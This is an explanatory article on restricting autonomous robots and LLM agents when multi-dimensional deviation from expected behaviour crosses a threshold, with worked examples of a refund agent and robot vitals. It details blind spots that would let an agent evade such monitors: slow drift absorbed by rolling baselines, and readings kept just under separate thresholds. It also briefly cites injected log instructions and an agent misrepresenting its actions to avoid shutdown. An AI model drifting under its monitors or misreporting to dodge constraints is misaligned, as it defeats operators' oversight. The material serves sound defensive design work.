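# Using multi-dimensional deviation from expected behaviour to restrict autonomous systems

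## What it means to restrict a system when its behaviour deviates

An autonomous system is a robot or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots and programs built on large language models that read email, query databases and place orders. The people who run such a system usually know roughly how long a task normally takes, how many steps it needs and how often something goes wrong. They can attach a monitor that measures these quantities while the system works, computes how far they are from their expected values, and reduces what the system may do once the distance grows too large.

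The monitor reduces the system's level of autonomy, meaning how much the system may do before a human or a simpler controller must decide. This need not mean a shutdown. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that loses the power to execute orders but may still analyse securities and propose orders of up to $1,000. The agent's model, tools and credentials have not changed, but its actions have begun to follow untrusted text from outside sources more than they should. Monitoring evidence of this is enough to restrict the agent, and nobody has to establish first whether something has "confused" or "poisoned" the model.

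Several recent proposals for governing AI agents contain a version of this idea. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes documenting the normal behaviour of every agent in a company and continuously comparing the agent's conduct with that record. A deviation would lead to an alert, an access restriction or a human review, depending on its severity. The Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard requires agencies to monitor their agents continuously, and suggests measures such as alerts for high token use and slow responses. It leaves open the hard part, which is how an agency should weigh one unusual reading against another.

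### The loop

The method repeats six steps: expect, observe, subtract, combine, compare with a threshold, and restrict. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity and accountability for autonomous agents, illustrates most of them with a single quantity, response time. Over thirty days, an agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15 milliseconds. The platform now observes a response time of 280 milliseconds, which is 80 above the average. The paper sets the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The deviation exceeds this, so the platform sends a human an automated alert.

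Response time is one axis, a measured quantity on which a monitor compares observed with expected behaviour. The expected values come from a baseline, which here is the agent's own history but could also be a specification, a model's prediction, or a reference system that already works well. The residual, 80 milliseconds, is the observed value minus the expected one. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives a z-score of 5.3. Z-scores let a monitor put response times and error counts on one scale.

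Engineers had most of this vocabulary before software agents existed. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines "residual" in terms of a comparison with model equations. The wider sense, observed minus expected whatever the baseline, suits software agents better because nobody can write down the equations of a language model at work. IFAC defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation from the "acceptable / usual / standard condition" of a system. These three adjectives can describe different conditions. For example, if a system does something unacceptable every day, a monitor that uses past behaviour as its baseline will register no deviation.

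With several axes, the monitor needs the fourth step, which combines the residuals into a single number, the divergence measure. *Agent Drift* (2026) merges 12 quantities from four categories into its Agent Stability Index, with a weight of 0.30 on the consistency of an agent's responses and 0.25 on its patterns of tool use. A simple average of the absolute z-scores would also count as a divergence measure, as would the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between axes.

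The threshold is the value of the divergence measure at which a restriction begins. It can produce false alarms, which are restrictions without a real fault, and misses, which are real faults that bring no restriction. On a normally distributed quantity, limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm about once in 370 observations, so a monitor that takes an independent reading every minute would raise nearly four a day. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges the risk of a miss, since the check would have passed the response time if it had been off by only 30 milliseconds, whatever the cause.

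After a restriction the fallback takes over. It may be a human operator, a reduced set of permissions, a full stop or, in the engineering practice of runtime assurance, a simpler controller that the designers trust more. *AgentCap* (2026), a permission system for language-model agents, has two stages of fallback and reaches them through a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. Each anomalous outcome multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal outcome closes one hundredth of the gap between the score and 1:

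- after an anomaly, *t′* = *t*(1 − *d*), with *d* = 0.3
- after a normal outcome, *t′* = *t* + *r*(1 − *t*), with *r* = 0.01

An agent's trust score falls from 0.8 to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274 over three anomalies in a row. The agent loses the right to write data after the second anomaly. After the third, the system revokes all its capabilities and confines it to a sandbox, an isolated environment. Recovery is much slower. By the same formulas, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8 after one anomaly. The constants in these formulas are choices, and they greatly affect how soon an agent is sandboxed, which took from one to ten anomalies across the 23 settings tested in the paper. The score also counts each outcome only as anomalous or not, so a large deviation lowers trust no more than a slight one, whereas a divergence measure retains the size of the deviation.

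*Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) distinguishes monitoring in the narrow sense, which sends an alarm to an operator, from automatic protection, which starts a countermeasure by itself when the state is dangerous. Restricting autonomy by threshold is a form of automatic protection. According to Isermann, limit checks are simple and reliable, but they react only after a relatively large change and usually cannot identify the fault. Any scheme that acts only when a single number crosses a threshold has both weaknesses.

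A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone to intervene safely. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers specify, in addition to a threshold, which assumption they are monitoring, which signal tests it and how often, what response follows and by what deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The paper also recommends monitoring for gradual degradation as well as sudden violations. Repeated replanning, tasks taking longer and a weakening grip can show that a robot's safety margin is shrinking before any single event counts as a failure.

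### Fixed rules and the system's own confidence

A fixed rule forbids an action outright, such as emailing anyone outside the company or transferring more than $200. It needs no baseline or statistics, but someone has to think of the action beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by agencies from five countries, gives an example of what can happen when nobody does. An agent that installs software patches has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

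Fixed rules can also miss harm that comes from repeating a permitted action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to restart a certain service. An attacker plants an instruction in a log entry that makes the agent restart the service repeatedly. Each restart is within the rules, but the repeated restarts keep the service from coming back up. A count of tool calls would expose the pattern.

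RATION, the monitor that Du and colleagues built, uses both kinds of trigger. It turns the user's request into explicit constraints, such as a permitted email recipient, and blocks any action that breaks one. It also counts total tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). The threshold for each count is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs on similar tasks. If a call would cross a threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by 50% to avoid interrupting again immediately.

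The milder response makes sense because outright blocking would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. If new harmless runs resemble the old ones, about one in twenty will exceed any given threshold, and between 5 and 15 percent will exceed at least one of the three. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, Du and colleagues report that RATION cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent. That reduction reflects the fixed rules and the behavioural thresholds together, not the thresholds alone. RATION also skips the fourth step of the loop. It checks its three quantities separately, so an agent slightly below all three thresholds passes.

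Deviation monitoring can also miss harmful actions that fixed rules would catch. One disastrous action in an otherwise ordinary task barely changes a count or an average. Deleting the firewall logs, for example, might take a single extra tool call. A rule that protects the logs would stop the first attempt, while a monitor of call counts would probably detect nothing unusual. Fixed rules should therefore cover forbidden actions that can be named in advance, and the deviation monitor should cover what the rules leave out.

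Many systems can estimate how likely they are to be right, but restricting a system whenever that estimate falls could miss deviations and restrict normal behaviour. The estimate concerns the system's own answer, and it can stay high while behaviour goes badly wrong. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instruction may carry it out with complete confidence, while a cautious agent may report doubt about a task it is handling as usual. A trigger that relies on self-report also lets the agent influence whether it is restricted, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. Tool calls and refused requests, by contrast, can be logged by software other than the agent.

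A related approach estimates an agent's internal state and intervenes based on that estimate. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) tested several such triggers, including one that pauses an agent when its estimated frustration reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another that calls for clarification when confusion reaches 0.6 without any sign of reflection. The paper concludes that triggers based on emotional estimates fail to time interventions well, though its thresholds were untuned first guesses. While these two triggers compare a state with an absolute level, another in the same study measures deviation by looking for a drop in the tone of the agent's written reasoning between a baseline period and a recent one, although this signal still comes from the agent's own words.

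Confidence can be one dimension among several. *Agent Drift* includes it in a useful form, by comparing an agent's prediction of its own accuracy with its actual accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists model uncertainty alongside task progress, timing and how close people are.

### Origins

The oldest part of the scheme comes from factories. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart in a 1924 memo. It plots a measurement over time, with limits usually three standard deviations either side of the average, to help a manufacturer tell ordinary variation from a change that has a specific cause. Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, introduced what is now called the Mahalanobis distance. Harold Hotelling combined several measurements in one procedure in 1947, in work on bombsights, and Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2007), in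 *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, credit him with founding multivariate process control. They warn that monitoring related quantities independently "can be very misleading". The multivariate chart instead plots a single distance from the target, and it needs only an upper limit because a small distance means the process is close to its target. From the early 1970s, control engineers, Beard and Jones among the first, developed fault detection that compares a machine's measured outputs with those of a mathematical model. In these systems, a detected fault could lead directly to a fallback. Isermann describes a valve that controls cabin pressure in passenger aircraft. The valve has two electric motors, one of them on standby, and the fault detector has to recognise a fault in the working motor so that the other can take over.

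### A refund agent and three cases

In an invented example of the fourth step, an online shop uses a software agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, and either pays the refund or passes the request to staff. Its monitor tracks three axes: tool calls per task, tokens per task, and refused permission requests per 100 tasks. A permission request is refused when the agent asks for access it does not have, such as to another customer's record, and the shop's access controls deny it.

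| Axis | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 20 | 4 |
| Tokens per task | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused permission requests per 100 tasks | 2 | 1 |

Tool calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. This is expected, since each call usually gives the agent more text to read. The number of refused requests is independent of both.

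In the first of three example readings, case A, the agent makes 28 tool calls and uses 70,000 tokens, with the usual 2 refusals. The residuals are 8, 20,000 and 0, and dividing each by its standard deviation gives z-scores of 2, 2 and 0. Case B has the same 28 calls but only 30,000 tokens, so its token z-score is −2. In case C, calls and tokens are exactly as expected, but there are 6 refusals, four standard deviations above normal.

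| Case | Tool calls | Tokens | Refusals | z-scores | Average absolute z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 70,000 | 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 1.33 |
| B | 28 | 30,000 | 2 | (2, −2, 0) | 1.33 |
| C | 20 | 50,000 | 6 | (0, 0, 4) | 1.33 |

Cases A, B and C are different situations with identical averages. Case A could be a customer with a long, complicated order history. In case B, the agent has made many more calls than usual but handled much less text, which breaks the normal relation between the two. It may be stuck repeating a lookup that returns nothing, or the shop may have installed a tool with shorter replies. In case C, somebody may have planted instructions in a customer's message that send the agent after other people's records, or an administrator may have withdrawn a permission without telling anyone.

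Two of the conditions that Bersimis and colleagues relay for any multivariate procedure apply directly to this table. The procedure should take the relationships among the variables into account, and it should help identify the problem when something is wrong. The average absolute z-score does neither. It is 1.33 in all three cases, so any threshold on it restricts the agent in all of them or in none. Separate limits at three standard deviations would restrict the agent only in C and would ignore the odd combination in B. In which of the three cases should the agent lose autonomy?

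## Where the expected values come from

The refund agent's monitor uses expected values of 20 tool calls per task and 2 refused permission requests per 100 tasks. Such a value can be a statistical expectation, which describes what is usual and comes from records of how the system has behaved, or a normative expectation, which describes what is required and comes from a rule, a contract or a designer's decision. Subtraction gives a residual in both cases, but the residual measures departure from usual behaviour in the first case and departure from a requirement in the second.

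Refused requests show the difference. If the average is 2 per batch of 100 tasks and the standard deviation is 1, a batch with no refusals has a z-score of −2 and a batch with 4 has a z-score of 2, so the two are equally unusual statistically. But if the shop's rule is that the agent should never ask for access it does not have, the batch with no refusals is perfect, the batch with 4 is bad, and even an ordinary batch with 2 breaks the rule.

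A monitor can only use a normative baseline where someone can state what the system should do. Nobody can derive from the shop's policy that a refund should take 20 tool calls, so the expected value for that axis has to come from what is usual. Most real monitors use both kinds of baseline, and the operator needs to know which kind each axis uses before deciding how seriously to take an alarm on it.

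### Specifications, predictions and planners

A specification is the most direct normative baseline. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for governing AI agents while they run, and one of its components checks sequences of actions against written rules. In the paper's example, the component reports a violation if an agent calls a bank-transfer tool and no agent with the role of manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds. The rule needs no history of the agent's behaviour, so it works from the agent's first day.

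Robot specifications often give numerical limits, which tend to need supplementing with statistics. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) use the maximum speed of 1.0 metre per second for a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled research robot. Their monitor counts how many seconds in a row the robot exceeds this speed or stands almost still. The robot's design determines the speed limit but not how many seconds should cause concern. Ramesh and colleagues found by experiment that the count usually stays below three or four seconds while the robot is working well.

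A second source of expected values is a model that predicts what should happen next. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a ground robot uses a simulator that contains a copy of the robot and of every obstacle the robot has information about. Before the task begins, the robot runs the simulator several times and stores a probability distribution for its position at each moment. While driving, it compares its measured position with the stored prediction once a second.

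The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It runs from 0 for a complete surprise to 1 for the most expected outcome, so a low value means a large deviation. For a normal distribution, an index of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96 in either direction. The robot computes the index separately for each coordinate and uses the lowest value.

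In live tests with 20 runs per condition, the index averaged 0.91 when the robot drove over sandbags that were in its simulator and 0.60 when it drove over sandbags that were not. When a box that was missing from the simulator blocked the path, the average was 0.26. The sandbags were equally hard to cross in both sandbag conditions, but the scores differed because the index measures how well the model predicts the robot's behaviour. A robot that struggles exactly as predicted therefore scores high.

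Conlon and colleagues therefore use the deviation to trigger a second assessment when the index is low, not to decide how much autonomy the robot should have. In this assessment, the robot adds whatever its camera has detected to the simulator, runs ten new simulations from its current position, and computes its confidence of reaching the goal within a time limit. That limit, 60 seconds in the main experiments, is a normative expectation and stays fixed during the task, while the prediction can change. The two stages also save computing time, because checking the index took about 0.003 seconds and a full assessment took about 46 seconds.

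In a demonstration, the team set the trigger at 0.05 and put a box in the robot's way. The robot reported "very bad confidence", and the human supervisor took over and drove it around the box. The supervisor then returned control to the robot, which ran a new assessment and reported "very good confidence". The supervisor approved it to continue on its own. This happened in ten runs, with the paper's first author as the supervisor, so it shows that the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how other operators would use it.

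*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) measured the benefit more directly in an earlier simulation. A delivery robot chose among three destinations, with craters and dust that could hinder it on the way. In one condition the obstacles moved after ten steps, which made the robot's map wrong. Over 100 attempts per method, a robot that reassessed its chances when surprised completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed them only at the start. The two did equally well when the map stayed correct. The robot's model matched the simulated world exactly except for the obstacles it had no information about, so it was more accurate than any real robot's model.

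A third kind of baseline is the output of an expert planner, a program that computes how the task would go under ideal conditions. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studies a robot that can either drive itself or take commands from a remote operator. A planner with a static map of the building continually computes how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The residual is this ideal speed minus the actual speed. The planner has no information about unexpected obstacles, so the speed it computes is close to the best the robot could achieve, and some shortfall is normal.

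The controller smooths the residual, giving the newest value a weight of 0.06 and the previous smoothed value a weight of 0.94. In the first version, a smoothed error above 0.07 metres per second switched control between the human and the software. Chiou and colleagues had chosen the weights and the threshold by replaying earlier trials and matching when human operators had switched. But in a pilot test, the controller switched far too often. They replaced the plain threshold with a set of rules, one of which prevents a switch while the robot is reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

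The new version did well in simulation but had problems with a real robot and 12 operators. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it while the planner was still computing speeds towards the middle of the room, so the residual measured their deviation from a task they were no longer doing. The controller treated this as poor driving and took over, and the operators took control back. Trials with the automatic controller averaged 15.1 switches, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch, and were not significantly faster.

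### Baselines from past behaviour

Software agents rarely have a simulator or an ideal planner, so their baselines usually come from records. The simplest baseline is a fixed sample. *Agent Drift*'s stability index, for instance, uses a 20-interaction baseline. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), a framework for detecting anomalies in data streams, defines a fixed reference group as all observations from a probationary period.

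A moving window keeps only the most recent observations. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, uses this method for agents built on language models. His monitor computes a z-score for each measured quantity, using the quantity's mean and standard deviation over a rolling window of 80 observations by default. He recommends calibrating the window length and sensitivity during a "quiet period" of normal operation. The mean and standard deviation continue to update afterwards.

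*No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* also describes a landmark window, which keeps all data since a chosen moment. A single project can use both fixed and moving references. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of data from e-commerce operations, compares new data from the retailer Trendyol with a static reference set collected before any drift, which also greatly reduces the computation needed. On another dataset, it compares each window with the one immediately before it.

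How well each of these works depends on how the behaviour changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of change: abrupt; incremental, where the distribution shifts smoothly; gradual, where observations come from a mixture of the old and new distributions; and reoccurring, such as seasonal patterns. Incremental change is the hardest of these to handle with a moving baseline.

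### Why a moving baseline absorbs slow drift

Suppose a quantity rises by the same amount *c* at every reading, with no noise, and the window holds the latest *w* readings including the current one. The readings in the window are then evenly spaced. Their average lies halfway back, so the current reading exceeds it by

- residual = *c*(*w* − 1)/2

The standard deviation of *w* evenly spaced numbers is

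- standard deviation = *c*√((*w*² − 1)/12)

Dividing the first by the second gives

- *z* = √3 × √((*w* − 1)/(*w* + 1))

The slope *c* cancels out because a steeper ramp increases the residual and the standard deviation by the same factor. The z-score is 1.71 with Shukla's window of 80 and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for longer windows, so it never reaches a limit of 3, however fast or far the quantity climbs.

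This holds once the ramp has filled the window. At the start, most of the window still contains old readings, and a steep ramp stands out against them. If the quantity was constant before, the z-score stays above 3 for the first 23 readings of the ramp and then drops below 3, while the quantity continues to rise. With ordinary noise, a slow ramp does not bring the typical z-score to 3 even at the start. By the same arithmetic, reaching 3 in a window of 80 takes a rise of more than about 0.38 standard deviations per reading. For the refund agent, each task would have to use 1.5 more tool calls than the one before.

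A slower drift can do a lot of damage without setting off the monitor. Let the refund agent's average rise from 20 calls by 0.1 call per task, with the usual standard deviation of 4:

| Tasks since the drift began | Average calls | z-score, fixed baseline | Expected calls, rolling window of 80 | z-score, rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 28 | 2.0 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 120 | 32 | 3.0 | 28 | 0.86 |
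| 200 | 40 | 5.0 | 36 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 60 | 10.0 | 56 | 0.86 |

After 400 tasks the agent makes three times as many calls as before, but the rolling z-score is no higher than it was after 80 tasks. Noise will occasionally push individual readings over the limit, but no more often late in the drift than early. A longer window raises the typical z-score in this example, to 1.70 with 800 readings, but never above 1.73.

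A landmark window does better for a while if it contains a long stable history, because a new ramp stands out until it makes up roughly three tenths of the record. After that, the z-score falls towards 1.73 here too, because the drift has become a large part of the baseline.

Exponential smoothing discounts old values even faster. Shukla's monitor combines the z-scores on each axis into a score and compares it with a running average, in which the newest value has weight λ and the previous average has weight 1 − λ. If the value rises steadily by *c* per step, such an average trails it by *c*(1 − λ)/λ. With his default λ of 0.25, the lag is 3*c*, or just three steps of change. In the refund example, the smoothed average would be 59.7 calls when the agent is making 60.

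In Shukla's system the effect is stronger still, because the smoothed average follows scores that already come from rolling z-scores. A steady ramp in the raw measurements produces a constant z-score, and a running average catches up with a constant completely. Shukla nonetheless reports that the smoothed thresholds respond well to gradual drift in simulation. The simulated drift may have been steep compared with the noise, so that the monitor caught it near the start. His average detection time for goal drift, 5.6 seconds, suggests this, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that changes over weeks.

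Chiou and colleagues use the same smoothing formula with nearly the opposite effect. Smoothing becomes dangerous when its output serves as the expected value, but they smooth the residual instead. Their expected speed comes from the planner and does not depend on how the robot has been driving. If the robot's shortfall keeps growing, the smoothed error grows with it, about 16 steps behind.

### Catching slow drift

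One remedy is to compare the average of one window of tasks with the average of the next. Tool calls normally vary by 4, so the mean of 80 tasks is much more precise than the count from a single task. In the refund example, neighbouring windows of 80 tasks differ by 8 calls on average, about 11 times the standard error of the difference, so the test would find the drift easily even though both windows move. However, it can miss slower drift. If the agent adds only 0.01 call per task, neighbouring windows differ by 0.8 calls, or 1.3 standard errors, and that difference never grows. A fixed reference would show a difference of nearly 10 calls after 1,000 tasks.

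Leaving a gap between the two windows increases the difference. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes a method that uses non-adjacent windows to detect gradual changes in the event logs of business processes. The user has to choose in advance which kind of change to look for. On logs that contain only sudden changes, the gradual setting reports them as gradual.

Window length involves a similar choice. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at detecting sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. Adaptive windows are meant to avoid this choice. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes one such method, ADWIN, which keeps lengthening its window while the data look stable and repeatedly compares older and newer parts of it. ADWIN therefore keeps the data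 from a long stable period until something changes.

The same paper describes the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations from a reference value instead of judging each one alone. If the refund agent makes 2 extra calls on every task, the z-score averages only 0.5, but the sum reaches about 10 after 20 tasks. Working versions subtract a small allowance at each step so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. The reference value still has to stay fixed, or at least change much more slowly than the behaviour.

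### When the change is legitimate

Slow drift is a reason to use a fixed baseline, but a fixed baseline treats every lasting change as a deviation. Suppose the shop introduces a fraud check that takes 14 extra tool calls. The refund agent now makes 34 calls on a normal task, a z-score of 3.5, so most ordinary refunds cross the limit. The monitor would keep restricting the agent for following the shop's new policy until somebody changed the expected value. A rolling window would adjust by itself within 80 tasks, but it would adjust to a fault in the same way.

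A task that varies from day to day causes the same problem. If the agent handles both refunds and fraud investigations, the investigations will look abnormal compared with refunds. A single baseline that allowed enough variation to avoid these false alarms would also hide real trouble.

In MI9, Wang and colleagues therefore give the drift detector a separate baseline for each goal. The baseline records how often each kind of event occurs while the agent pursues that goal, which tools the agent uses, and in what sequence. The detector looks for behaviour that changes while the goal stays the same. In one of their examples, a compliance agent with the goal "monitor trading thresholds" starts to issue fewer alerts. No single missing alert breaks a rule, but the pattern no longer matches the baseline for that goal, so the detector triggers a human review.

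For events that fall into categories, the detector uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For a baseline distribution *P* and a recent distribution *Q*:

- KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))
- JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

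If the agent uses a tool that never appears in the baseline, the KL divergence of the recent distribution from the baseline is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no events in common. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) lists both measures among the ways to compare a sliding window with a fixed reference window.

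Suppose the refund agent's baseline is 50 percent order lookups, 30 percent policy checks and 20 percent payments, and in recent tasks the shares are 50, 10 and 40 percent. The share of policy checks has fallen by two thirds and the share of payments has doubled, yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a serious change can produce such a small value, the alarm threshold cannot be chosen from the scale alone.

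MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test for continuous quantities such as response time. The test ranks recent and baseline measurements together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It does not need normally distributed data, which is useful because a few response times are often very long.

Using separate baselines for different goals requires a way to establish which goal the agent is pursuing. If the agent's declaration were enough, a compromised agent could declare a new goal and receive a baseline that fits its new behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' design, the system checks declared goals against behaviour and outside context, and adopts a new baseline only when the declared change matches a consistent pattern. It also continues to monitor for manipulation during this process. But consistency is weak evidence that a change is legitimate, because an agent following an attacker's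 instructions may behave very consistently.

Each goal also needs enough data for a baseline. An agent with 20 equally common goals has a twentieth of its observations for each, and none for a goal it has just received. In these cases, MI9 can use a baseline from a similar goal, start with conservative thresholds, or use general anomaly detection until more data arrive. Its detector reports deviations as risk factors, which may contribute to one of four containment steps.

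There is little evidence that the detector itself works. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, for which Google's Gemini models generated the agents' activity logs and evaluated the results. They report that MI9 detected 99.8 percent of violations, but that figure is for all six of its mechanisms together. Most of the scenarios with a violation involved attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and a rule or a permission check may have caught many of these without the baselines.

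Keeping a separate baseline for each goal does not settle the case of the fraud check either, since the goal is still to process refunds. Somebody has to confirm that the policy changed and approve a new expected value. Approval can also let drift through if each new baseline only has to resemble the previous one. If the shop accepts any change of up to two standard deviations, or 8 calls, three updates could take the agent from 20 calls to 44 without anyone approving a change of 24 calls. The shop can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and checking every proposed update against both it and the current one.

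## Choosing what to measure and putting it on a common scale

The refund agent's monitor tracks tool calls, tokens and refused requests, which are attractive partly because software already logs them. Robot builders are also tempted to use whatever is already recorded. *How is my robot?* (Henkel, 2024) lists the clock, processor and memory among the ready-made diagnostics in ROS, an open-source framework for robot software. These readings help to find software faults, but a robot can drive into a wall while its processor load stays normal. A monitor detects a problem only if the problem changes at least one of its axes, so no later step can make up for a badly chosen set of axes.

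### What a good set of axes needs

Every known hazard should affect at least one axis. Ramesh and colleagues set this as the ideal for their robot monitor, and they list which axes each hazard in their experiments should affect. For example, laser scanner noise should affect three of the five axes: the noise reading, the robot's speed and its progress towards the goal.

An axis should also change early enough for a restriction to help. A count of collisions covers the collision hazard, but it rises only after a collision. Scanner noise gives earlier warning. In the team's preliminary tests, a noise variance of 0.7 hardly affected the robot's driving, while at 1.4 the robot was more likely to halt or fail, so a monitor that reacts at 1.0 has some time to restrict the robot before noise reaches the higher level.

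Highly correlated axes add little information and distort the total. The refund agent's tool calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.8, and a long order history raises both, so a plain average counts one long task almost twice.

Finally, the monitored component should not be able to corrupt the measurement. Localisation software, which estimates where a robot is, usually reports its own confidence. To avoid assumptions about the software, Ramesh and colleagues compare two position estimates instead of using that figure. The comparison can also expose software that reports high confidence in a wrong estimate. The developer post *[Release] runtime_integrity v0.3-alpha* (2026) makes a similar case for learned controllers. Such a controller has no information about whether the robot carried out a command or slipped on an oily floor, so the tool compares the commanded motion with the actual motion.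 For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to take payment data from the payment provider's records and not from the agent's own summary.

This last requirement conflicts with the aim of keeping redundancy low. Two independent measurements of the same position are redundant while everything works, but comparing them is the only way to notice when one is wrong.

### Where axes come from

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a type of hazard analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. They can then work out which measurement would reveal each effect in time. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) takes some of its faults from an FMEA of a rover's sensors and motors, including extra friction in a motor and a constant offset in the motion sensor.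 The rover's steering may correct for such a fault, but the correction should cause a spike in the turning rate, so the paper uses turning rate as one of its axes.

Records of past failures show which hazards have caused failures in practice. After damage to a motor circuit, the Mars rover Spirit dragged the affected wheel for the rest of its working life. Swinton and colleagues simulate a fault of this kind. However, records omit failures that nobody recognised and those that have not happened yet. A new software agent has few recorded failures, and an attacker has no reason to repeat a recorded one.

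Expert choice is faster, and the result is easy to explain to an operator, but two reasonable experts may choose differently, and so may the same experts a year later. In the first version of their framework, in 2021, Ramesh and colleagues proposed radio signal strength, the gap between expected and actual speed, acceleration, the growth of the explored area, and localisation error. By 2022 they had dropped signal strength and explored area and added progress towards the goal and scanner noise. Either list may suit a particular mission. If a robot drove out of radio range, the change would register on a monitor using the first list, but might not register on one using the second until the robot stopped.

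Ramesh and colleagues also mention principal component analysis (PCA) as a way of finding axes in large amounts of operating data. PCA replaces the measured quantities with uncorrelated combinations of them, and the user usually keeps only the few that vary most. This removes redundancy, but it can also discard a combination that hardly varies in normal operation and would reveal a fault.

For example, the refund agent's three axes have a total variance of 3 after conversion to z-scores. PCA gives three components: one in which calls and tokens rise together (variance 1.8), one for refused requests (variance 1) and one in which calls and tokens move in opposite directions (variance 0.2). Dropping the third component loses only 7 percent of the variance. But in case B the z-scores for calls and tokens are 2 and −2. These cancel to zero on the first component, so the whole deviation lies on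 the third, which PCA would discard.

Machine learning can produce axes that don't correspond to any named quantity, which makes it even harder to check which hazards they cover. It is therefore sensible to start with a hazard analysis, then add quantities that past failures have shown to matter, and use PCA mainly to find duplicates among the candidates.

### The five robot vitals

*Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh et al., 2022) is a good example because it gives every step from sensor reading to final score. The idea comes from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level into a score of how ill a patient is. The robot has five axes, called "vitals", and a function converts each into a number between 0 and 1. The paper calls this number the probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that its performance has degraded so far that it is likely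 to do its task badly or break down.

The monitor calculates progress towards the goal from how quickly the remaining distance shrinks. A filter compares the last few readings with steady progress and returns a similarity between −1 and 1. Jerk, the rate of change of vertical acceleration, increases on bumpy ground. The localisation vital detects when the wheels spin but the robot is stuck. When this happens, the position estimate from the wheels keeps changing while the other estimate does not, so the monitor counts the consecutive seconds in which the gap between them changes. The speed vital counts seconds spent almost still or above the maximum speed. To measure scanner noise, the monitor rearranges the laser readings into a square image and estimates its noise variance.

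With the paper's constants filled in, the functions give these values:

| Vital | Reading *x* | Suffering function | Mild reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Similarity to steady progress | 1/(1 + e^(6*x* + 0.9)) | 0.06 at 0.3 | 0.71 at −0.3 |
| Jerk | Change in vertical acceleration | 1 − 0.997e^(−0.617*x*²) | 0.00 at 0 | 0.15 at 0.5 |
| Localisation | Seconds of changing gap | 0.2*x*, at most 1 | 0.20 at 1 | 0.80 at 4 |
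| Speed | Seconds still or too fast | 1/(1 + e^(−1.5*x* + 3.75)) | 0.10 at 1 | 0.90 at 4 |
| Scanner noise | Noise variance | 1/(1 + e^(−5*x* + 5)) | 0.18 at 0.7 | 0.88 at 1.4 |

Ramesh and colleagues chose the constants in the jerk function so that the result would be close to 1 at a jerk of 0.5, where their simulated robot was in danger of toppling. However, the printed formula gives 0.15 there and reaches 0.9 only at a jerk of about 1.9. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed constants, this vital contributed very little.

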